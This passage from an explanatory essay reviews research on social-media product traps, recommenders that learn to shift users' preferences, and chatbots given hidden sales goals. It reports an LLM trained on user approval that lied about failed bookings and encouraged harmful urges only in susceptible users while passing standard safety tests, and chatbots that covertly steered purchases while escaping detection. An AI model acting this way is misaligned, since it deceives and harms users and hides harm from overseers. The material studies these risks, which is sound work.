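3. **Leaving together.** She decides whether all the participating students, including her, deactivate their accounts or keep them.

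To get honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would generate a random offer. If the offer was higher than the lowest amount a student said she would accept, she could receive the full offer for leaving. Otherwise she would keep her account without payment. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate. A student who would leave for $40 but asked for $100 would still get $120 if that were the offer, but would miss out on an offer of $70.

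In the third situation, some students might be willing to pay for everyone to leave, so the researchers changed the question. They first asked each student which outcome she preferred when no money was involved, and then how much she would give up to get it. They also told her that the other students would receive just enough money to compensate them for leaving, so that she need not worry about harming them.

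The average values for four weeks were as follows, with a minus sign where people would pay to have the accounts deactivated:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves after the others | $39 | $37 |
| Users all leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Non-users, if the users all leave | −$65 | −$39 |

The first row uses the standard method for measuring what a free service is worth, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to value Facebook at about $32 a month. By that measure, TikTok benefits its users a lot. But when the choice was between everyone having TikTok and nobody having it, the average user would have paid for nobody to have it. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that the average value for TikTok falls to −$43 when non-users are included.

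The two measures differ because the first compares being on TikTok with being the only person off it, while the third compares it with a campus where nobody uses it. The gap between them is $79 ($55 plus $24), which in the researchers' model is what it would cost the average user to be left out while others kept using TikTok. Non-users, who are already left out, put that cost at $65, which is close enough to give the estimate some support.

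Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. Each user is better off staying as long as the others stay, yet many would be better off if nobody used the product. Heavy use therefore doesn't necessarily show that people benefit. A student might refuse $50 to give up TikTok for a month and still wish that nobody had invented it.

The second row of the table shows that the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave even after the other students had been asked to leave. This makes it hard for students to quit by agreement, because each would be tempted to stay, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

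Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave the platform.

The researchers also asked people who would rather live in a world without the platform why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned the fear of missing out. For TikTok, 40% did, while 33% mentioned addiction and 31% entertainment. Addiction is now at issue in lawsuits over the design of these products. As a check, they ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can ignore without being left out of anything. Users put a positive value on these apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them, so a general dislike of technology or a quirk of the method can't explain the whole result.

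The exact figures deserve less trust than the pattern:

- **The mass deactivation never took place.** It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers did not manage anywhere. Instagram users thought on average that it had a 45% chance of happening.
- **Many people declined to take part.** Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing, and the final samples had 371 and 235 users. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% still said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.
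- **A month is not forever.** Although 60% of TikTok users preferred a joint break of four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have liked the idea of a holiday from it.

It seems safe to say that a substantial minority of the students felt trapped, and perhaps a majority.

Listerine's advertisers had to create fear by persuading each reader that her friends were secretly avoiding her. A social network company need not say anything, because people who join make staying away worse for their friends. But companies can still add to the pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out the people who don't own an iPhone. They also suggest that Instagram's disappearing posts may make users afraid to stay away for long.

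Closing one platform might not remove the fear of being left out, because if everyone moved to the same replacement, anyone who stayed off it would be left out again. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people's valuations of other social apps rose more when they imagined a ban on TikTok for everyone than when they imagined leaving it by themselves.

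The trap may extend to ordinary shopping. In a survey of 500 Americans for the 2024 paper, 44% of those who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers fit the earlier finding that Indonesian bank customers valued a platinum card less when more people could have one.

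## Models of recommenders that learn to change their users

Ranking software chooses posts by predicting how each user will react, but the posts may also change how she reacts in future. If so, software designed to maximize reactions over several weeks might get more of them by changing the user than by predicting her more accurately. An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what a system showed her. Field experiments can detect such a shift, but they can't easily show why the software produced it, so computer scientists have mostly studied the question with mathematical models and simulated users.

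### How changing the user can pay

Suppose an app shows Ana one post per round and counts her clicks. She clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. She clicks on an alarming post with probability 0.3 at first, but each one she is shown makes her more worried, which raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Rounds | Expected clicks, calm posts only | Expected clicks, alarming posts only |
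|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The app gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks from the first two alarming posts combined, and the fourth and fifth make up the difference. From the sixth round onwards, the alarming posts have brought in more expected clicks in total.

Software that maximises clicks on the next post alone will always pick a calm one, because a calm post has a 0.5 chance of being clicked and an alarming post has a 0.3 chance. Software that maximises total clicks over six rounds or more will start with alarming posts and keep showing them. It can learn to do this without a concept of fear or an instruction to frighten Ana, as long as it has enough records to detect that people who saw alarming posts early clicked more later.

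Training software on the next click is only a partial safeguard. If the app happened to show Ana three alarming posts while testing her tastes, her probability of clicking on the next one would reach 0.6, and even software trained this way would show her alarming posts from then on.

Most recommenders used to aim at the next click. YouTube, Meta and others have since worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and these worry researchers most. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time.

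Researchers' models mostly treat a user's chance of clicking as her preference. By that standard, Ana has come to prefer alarming posts, though if asked, she might say she would rather see fewer of them.

### Incentives that software may not find

An incentive can exist without affecting how software behaves. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if changing users would improve the software's score, "hidden" if the training method can't detect the incentive, and "revealed" if it can. The software may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, for example because the pattern is too hard to learn. In Ana's case, the incentive is present in any session of six rounds or more, but hidden from software that learns only from the next click.

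Krueger and his co-authors showed that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that a program plays against its own previous move. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore never cooperate, and programs with ordinary training almost never did.

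The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its current round. Programs that happened to cooperate had already benefited by the time the training method compared scores, so it kept and copied them.

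Something similar could happen at a company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. Each version might be optimized only for the next click, but the company would still favor any version that had made its users click more over the month.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a topic made them more interested in it, so some drift in their interests was inevitable. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests move faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders may be safer.

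The mix of users also changed. Users came back more often if they liked the top article, and after a few hundred steps one type of user typically dominated the site. A recommender can improve its predictions without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the users it predicts badly.

As a remedy, the researchers tried moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that a program that invested in changing one copy would leave the benefits to the next program. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not on the simulated news site.

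### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that influences people's opinions as a means of getting more engagement later. They draw the problem as a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. A recommendation can lead to a reward by two kinds of path:

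- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later click → later reward

Designers want the software to use the direct path rather than the path through the user's opinions, which allows tampering. The path through opinions is hard to remove because the software never observes them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because he spotted his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will probably react differently to an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect clicks even if the software keeps no record of those opinions. The designers could break the link by hiding past clicks from the software, but then it could not learn what anyone likes.

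The diagram shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

To see whether software would do this, they simulated a recommender and five users. The recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

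The recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With the left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried left-wing and centrist articles to find out what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left.
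3. For the rest of the session, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose opinions it could not change, it mostly recommended what the user already liked. The software used the same strategy with partisan users who were not part of its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler rule that picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks as the manipulative strategy. They find this troubling, because the software kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that gave up the manipulative strategy would lose few clicks. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of the simple rule's random articles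 polarised users too.

The result depends on the rule that opposing articles make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The rule may not hold widely, because polarization did not measurably change when Meta showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources.

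### Drift without planning

Preferences can also shift when the software has no strategy at all. In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards things they see and like, and away from things they see and dislike. Let c be how much Ana likes an item, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let η be how strongly each showing affects her. If the app shows her the same item n times, her final liking follows from her initial liking:

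1/cₙ² − 1 = (1/c₀² − 1) ÷ (1 + η)²ⁿ

Suppose she starts with a mild liking of 0.2 and η is 0.1. Her liking rises to about 0.47 after ten showings and 0.81 after twenty. If she had started at −0.2, it would have fallen to −0.81 after twenty showings.

In this model, the app can easily get high ratings by picking anything Ana mildly likes and repeating it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore set the software the harder goal of keeping people's preferences roughly where they began. They show that a recommender can do this by mixing items, if its catalogue is varied enough. Their model leaves out boredom, although they cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations.

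### Estimating shifts and penalising them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for designers to predict, before releasing a recommender, how it might change users' preferences. A model learns from a platform's existing records of what it offered people and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and how they change after each set of offers. Designers can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

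Predicting a shift does not show whether it is bad. Carroll and his co-authors avoid defining a bad shift by listing a few they consider "safe" and penalising the recommender for departing from them. One reference point is the preferences people started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed through what the researchers call "natural" shifts, those that would occur if the app showed items at random.

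They tested the idea on simulated users. They gave each item a user chose three scores, based on her preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The ordinary recommenders learned only from the first score, while the penalised ones learned from all three, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
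|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices were worth nothing by the users' original standards. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's preferences, though less. Adding the penalty to the far-sighted recommender cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on advertising. The loss was 14% when they trained the recommender on simulated behaviour that their model had learned from past choices.

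The researchers designed the simulation to give the software an incentive to change users' preferences. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so the software benefited from moving people towards those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that real users are more complicated and that not every real platform would create the same incentive.

### The lack of a neutral baseline

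The penalty depends on an estimate of how people would have changed without the recommender, and there may be no neutral way to define this. A random feed reflects the catalogue, so if most of the posts are alarming, the feed will be alarming too. The chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment was not neutral either.

People's initial preferences are not a good baseline either. If Ana becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, a recommender that scores everything by her old preferences won't show her political content. If Hayek was right that nearly all our wants come from other people, Ana may not have any uninfluenced preferences to use as a baseline.

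Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the size of a preference shift is the wrong thing to measure, because people welcome some shifts. A feed of cookery videos might turn Ana into a keen cook. A random feed would not have done that, so the penalty would apply to the videos even if she were delighted with the change.

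Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also have views about how their preferences change. They usually approve of learning something by choice and disapprove of somebody else trying to change their preferences, even when they can see it happening. Ashton and Franklin, like Klenk, do not think that manipulation has to be hidden.

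A recommender could use this information to warn people before showing them something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct any errors.

An advantage of this proposal is that it judges a new want by whether the person herself endorses it. But to give a useful warning, the platform must predict how a post will change someone, which is the hard part. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might manipulate people's meta-preferences. They expect this to be harder because meta-preferences are more stable. For example, a nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. It is still unclear how much harder it would be to manipulate meta-preferences.

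### Which version of a person should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a choice between different versions of the same person. Reinforcement learning usually scores each outcome with one fixed reward function, but in this paper the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the software can change.

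In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each further one scores +100. The software breaks even after two rounds and is ahead after three. More generally, the researchers prove that in simple cases where a change of mind is permanent, software will always change a person if the changed person yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one ever could. This holds when the software plans far enough ahead and scores each moment by the person's preferences at the time.

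Planning further ahead makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to work. That alone does not justify planning only for the short term, because a longer horizon can also let software account for harms that appear later. Clickbait, for example, wins the next click but makes people trust the site less, and only software that plans beyond that click can take the lost trust into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

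Carroll and colleagues then compare eight goals that designers might give the software, and find a problem with each:

| What the software tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | The software gains by making her easier to please |
| Satisfaction as she judges it at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it wins her over |
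| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | It can hold her to wishes that she has outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the software | It cannot help her improve on them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how her preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next item only | It may choose clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
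| Benefit to every version of her, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving someone's initial preferences can even make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and stay one.

The mathematics can't separate good influence from bad. The numbers that describe Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories could also describe a piano course that a student dreads at first and later loves. The designers have to decide which changes are acceptable, and the 2024 paper makes a good case that no formula can make that decision for them.

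### Language models that learn from users' approval

Chatbots raise a version of this problem because companies can train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and let it talk to users simulated by language models. They then trained it to produce more of the replies these users liked, and repeated the process several times.

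Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings that they tried:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge such as taking drugs, and the model encouraged them.
- **Booking.** When the booking tool failed, the model told users that it had booked their trip, or tried to talk them out of going.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
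- **Politics.** The model agreed strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded it, and gave those users descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned it the best ratings, because the other 98% would have disapproved of such encouragement. The model still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

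Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Averaging over all users also hides serious harm to a few of them.

Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filtering stopped the model from lying but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

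Most of these results do not show an induced preference shift. In the therapy setting, the model gave a single reply per conversation, approving of something the user already wanted. It pushed undecided users towards an action only in the advice setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic because its simulated users had a good experience after the harmful choice and then gave better ratings. The experiments also did not depend on long-range planning. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful.

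No real users took part, partly because exposing them to such a model would have been unethical. The closest human evidence the paper cites is from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training a language model on people's ratings can teach it to convince them that wrong answers are right, though this concerns beliefs more than preferences. A GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025, suggests that the more general risk of training on approval is real.

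### Whether real recommenders do this

Each recommender simulation assumes a rule for how recommendations change people. The simulations show that software can find and exploit such a rule, but not whether people follow it or how strongly. In Ana's example, each alarming post raised her chance of clicking on the next by 0.1, which is probably far too much. If the rise were only 0.01, alarming posts would catch up with calm ones after 41 rounds instead of five. Someone could scroll through 41 posts in a few minutes, but the software would need far more data to detect the pattern.

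In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. In 2024 Williams and colleagues wrote that the incentive for such influence had already been shown "empirically" in recommenders, but the evidence they cited was two simulation studies, one by Carroll's team and one by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

The 2023 experiment on X comes closer to real evidence. People who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative and began to follow conservative activists, which is what an induced preference shift might look like. But the formula Twitter had published that spring scored each post separately, rather than selecting a sequence of posts to change users. The result therefore fits Dean and Morgenstern's unplanned drift better than user tampering, unless engineers had chosen the formula by comparing engagement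 over long periods, as in Krueger's population-based training.

A platform could test for tampering directly by randomly assigning users to a recommender that plans for the next click or one that plans for the next month, and asking both groups what they want to see before and after the trial. Suppose the far-sighted recommender got fewer clicks than the other at first, changed what its users said they wanted, and later got enough extra clicks to more than make up the difference. That would be strong evidence of tampering.

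## Experiments with chatbots that steer purchases

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users until it learned to manipulate them. A company can make a chatbot manipulative more directly, by writing a sales target into its instructions. Since 2024, several research teams have tested this on real people by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, letting people ask it for advice, and comparing their choices with those of people who had a neutral chatbot or none.

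### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments on shopping, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers each to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from an online catalogue of 5,495 books priced from about $3 to $10. The researchers' software randomly selected a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, without telling participants. Someone unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

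Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search.** An ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chatbot.** The chatbot showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original description.
- **Persuasive chatbot.** The display was the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Labelled chatbot.** The researchers warned people that the persuasive chatbot would promote some books, and put a "Sponsored" label next to those books.
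- **Concealing chatbot.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own, and the gap of 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance. But telling the chatbot to persuade led about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book after an ordinary search to choose a sponsored one. The odds ratio is about 5.5, which corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.9, or three times the average for a fear appeal.

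The researchers used five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found no significant differences between them, so the ability to sell doesn't seem to be limited to one company's product.

These effects are far larger than those in field studies of advertising, but choices were easier to influence in this experiment. A television advert has to get people to go to a shop days later, whereas everyone here had already agreed to pick a book, and the chatbot described the options as they chose.

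### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score was the percentage of those books that were actually sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The average score is therefore lower than the share of people who suspected bias. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. With the concealing chatbot, only 14.6% reported bias, and about 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

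Some of those suspicions were probably not about the chatbot's persuasion. The figures imply that roughly one in ten people also reported bias when using the search page or the neutral chatbot. Search-page users who reported bias named books that were sponsored only 24% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The concealing chatbot therefore aroused little more suspicion than a shop that used no persuasion.

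The score of 35.1% for the labelled chatbot is harder to interpret, since the researchers had told these people about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly promoting a book doesn't count as bias. If so, the low score partly reflects the wording of the question.

### Whether labels and suspicion protect people

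With the warning and the "Sponsored" label, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labelled and unlabelled persuasive chatbots also ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so the comparison is not strictly randomised. Even a 12-point drop would have left about half of people choosing a sponsored book.

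A sponsorship label can't stop a chatbot from explaining it away, and the chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

In Friestad and Wright's model, people can discount a sales tactic once they recognise it. An earlier experiment suggests that recognition helps only a little. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) offered people a hypothetical choice between two products. A GPT-4 shopping assistant steered some people towards product A and others towards product B.

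| Participants | Chose A when steered to A | Chose A when steered to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the steering | 67% | 37% | 30 points |
| Did not notice | 76% | 31% | 45 points |

Overall, about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. The assistant influenced even those who noticed it was steering them. As with sponsored articles, the people who noticed may already have been harder to persuade.

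In this experiment 61% of people noticed the steering, compared with 22.3% for Salvi's persuasive chatbot. It is probably easier to see which product an assistant is promoting when there are only two. The researchers also asked whether the assistant had tried to influence the choice, which is more pointed than asking whether there was any bias.

A chatbot can also slip adverts into answers when the user hasn't asked what to buy. In *GenAI Advertising*, Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts. Participants had trouble spotting the adverts, and they rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once the researchers revealed the adverts, participants called them manipulative and intrusive. High ratings for a chatbot are therefore poor evidence that people would accept its methods.

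### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued the books they had chosen by offering each participant $1 in place of the book. In a pilot, almost everyone was willing to give it up for $2. At $1, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions of the shop.

The researchers conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since participants could easily have dropped a book they didn't want. But the software picked the sponsored books at random from lists of popular titles, so they were probably about as good as the rest. Participants may have kept them for that reason, however they chose them. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few can have been strongly attached to their choice.

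The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 1 percentage point among people who had used the search page, 3 points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and 5 points among those who had used any of the three persuasive chatbots. Roughly one in seven people who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive chatbot gave it up.

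This comes close to testing whether people still want something after learning how they came to want it. Most people kept the book, but the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have picked without the chatbot. Someone might prefer a thriller to a dollar and still wish she had chosen a history book.

Participants also rated shopping with a chatbot as a better experience than searching. They were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it within a month.

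### How the chatbots sold the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven types, which either promoted or disparaged a book. They searched 1,207 conversations for these tactics using three language models, and counted a tactic only when all three models found it. The results agreed well with human readers' judgments.

The table shows how much more often the persuasive chatbot used each tactic in the sponsored books' favour. The last column, which covers all three persuasive versions, shows how much more often people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot used the tactic entirely one-sidedly rather than evenly.

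| Tactic | Difference in use | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lavish praise for the sponsored book | 96 points | No clear association |
| Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 65 points | 11.8 points |
| Warnings or reservations about the other books | 55 points | 20.9 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 18.9 points |

Criticizing the alternatives thus predicted success better than praising the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its tactics during the conversation. If a reader says she hates long fantasy novels, the chatbot can honestly advise her against two of the other books, and she may already have been likely to pick the sponsored one.

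The result for praise is also weak evidence about whether praise works, because the persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation and there were almost no conversations without praise to compare.

Even so, flat descriptions are a tactic that ordinary adverts don't have. The poster in Ana's shop can make the $7 toothpaste sound good, but it can't make the other tubes sound dull. A chatbot can, because it describes the other products too. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than its descriptions of the others, and a customer who sees a short description may assume there is less to say about the book.

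The chatbot rarely lied outright. It made demonstrably false claims in favour of a book, such as an invented award, only about 3 percentage points more often when the book was sponsored. It more often made plausible claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, so a rule against false statements would not affect most of what it did.

### The cost of concealment

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was about 21 percentage points above chance with the concealing chatbot and 41 with the persuasive one. The concealing chatbot hid its steering mainly by promoting the sponsored books less strongly. Compared with the persuasive chatbot, its gap between sponsored and other books fell from 65 to 33 points for appeals to the reader's tastes, from 55 to 38 for warnings, and from 42 to 8 for flat descriptions. Such differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90%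 of the difference in the two chatbots' success.

A seller worried only about customers noticing has little reason to accept that loss, since more than three-quarters of the people using the persuasive chatbot reported no bias. Concealment makes more sense for a company that fears journalists or regulators will read its transcripts. It may also appeal more to sellers if customers grow warier of shopping assistants, though Salvi and colleagues expect this would make covert selling less effective too.

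The sizes of all these effects depend on the setting. Participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Both conditions probably made them easier to persuade than someone buying a $900 laptop. But the experiment promoted books at random, while a real advertiser would promote products to the customers most likely to want them. Each person used the shop only once. Regular customers might learn to distrust a chatbot after a few disappointing books, or come to trust it more.

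### When one choice is plainly worse

Choosing a sponsored book isn't clearly a mistake, because the choice is partly a matter of taste. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice with a right answer. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund each time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

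Both funds grow at the same rate, so the index can't affect which is better. For an investment of x units per period, the final value is proportional to:

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

| Invested per period | Provider A | Provider B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 | 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

Provider A is better for up to 66 units, and provider B for 67 or more. Anyone who picks the wrong one ends up with less, however the index changes.

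Of the participants who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The other participants got advice from a chatbot or a human, who promoted a provider chosen at random.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
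| Ordinary person earning commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser earning commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could improve people's decisions or make them much worse, depending on its instructions. It ran on GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, and the researchers gave it no particular arguments to use. When they asked the model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its bad advice.

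Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but knowing this made no measurable difference. The disclosure was too vague to show which provider earned the bank its bonus, so investors could not tell whether to trust the advice or do the opposite. A "Sponsored" label does identify the paid option, but the label in the bookshop had little more effect.

Of the people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better provider without help, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial knowledge may not be enough protection against bad advice. But many of these people may have just picked the lower percentage fee, which happens to be right for large investments. People following a rule of thumb may not know how to respond when a chatbot gives them a reason to abandon it.

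The chatbot clearly outperformed the ordinary people. Switching which provider it promoted changed the share of investors choosing the better one by about 54 percentage points, compared with 31 when ordinary people did the promoting. Its advantage over financial advisers is much less certain, because only 200 investors talked to an adviser. The chatbot did only slightly better than the advisers when promoting the worse provider, and that difference could easily be chance. There is weak evidence that it did better than them when promoting the better provider.

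The transcripts don't fully explain the chatbots' advantage. Chatbots and humans made mostly similar arguments, and most investors sent only one message to either. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' conversations as more persuasive, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. But this explains little, since it amounts to saying that the chatbots were more persuasive because their messages were more persuasive. The model was also rating its own work, although a model from another company gave similar results.

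The experiment has a clear right answer but low stakes. At the index's average rate of growth, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested all 100 units only about 6 pence. People might check the sums more carefully when choosing a pension. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite evidence that real investors also buy funds with needlessly high fees, and over thirty years a small difference in fees can add up to a large loss.

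Participants who got bad advice were slightly less satisfied with it. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot with no stated owner 3.75 on average, compared with 4.08 among those it had steered to the better provider. This gap is too small for customer ratings to reliably reveal bad advice.

### Hidden goals in everyday advice

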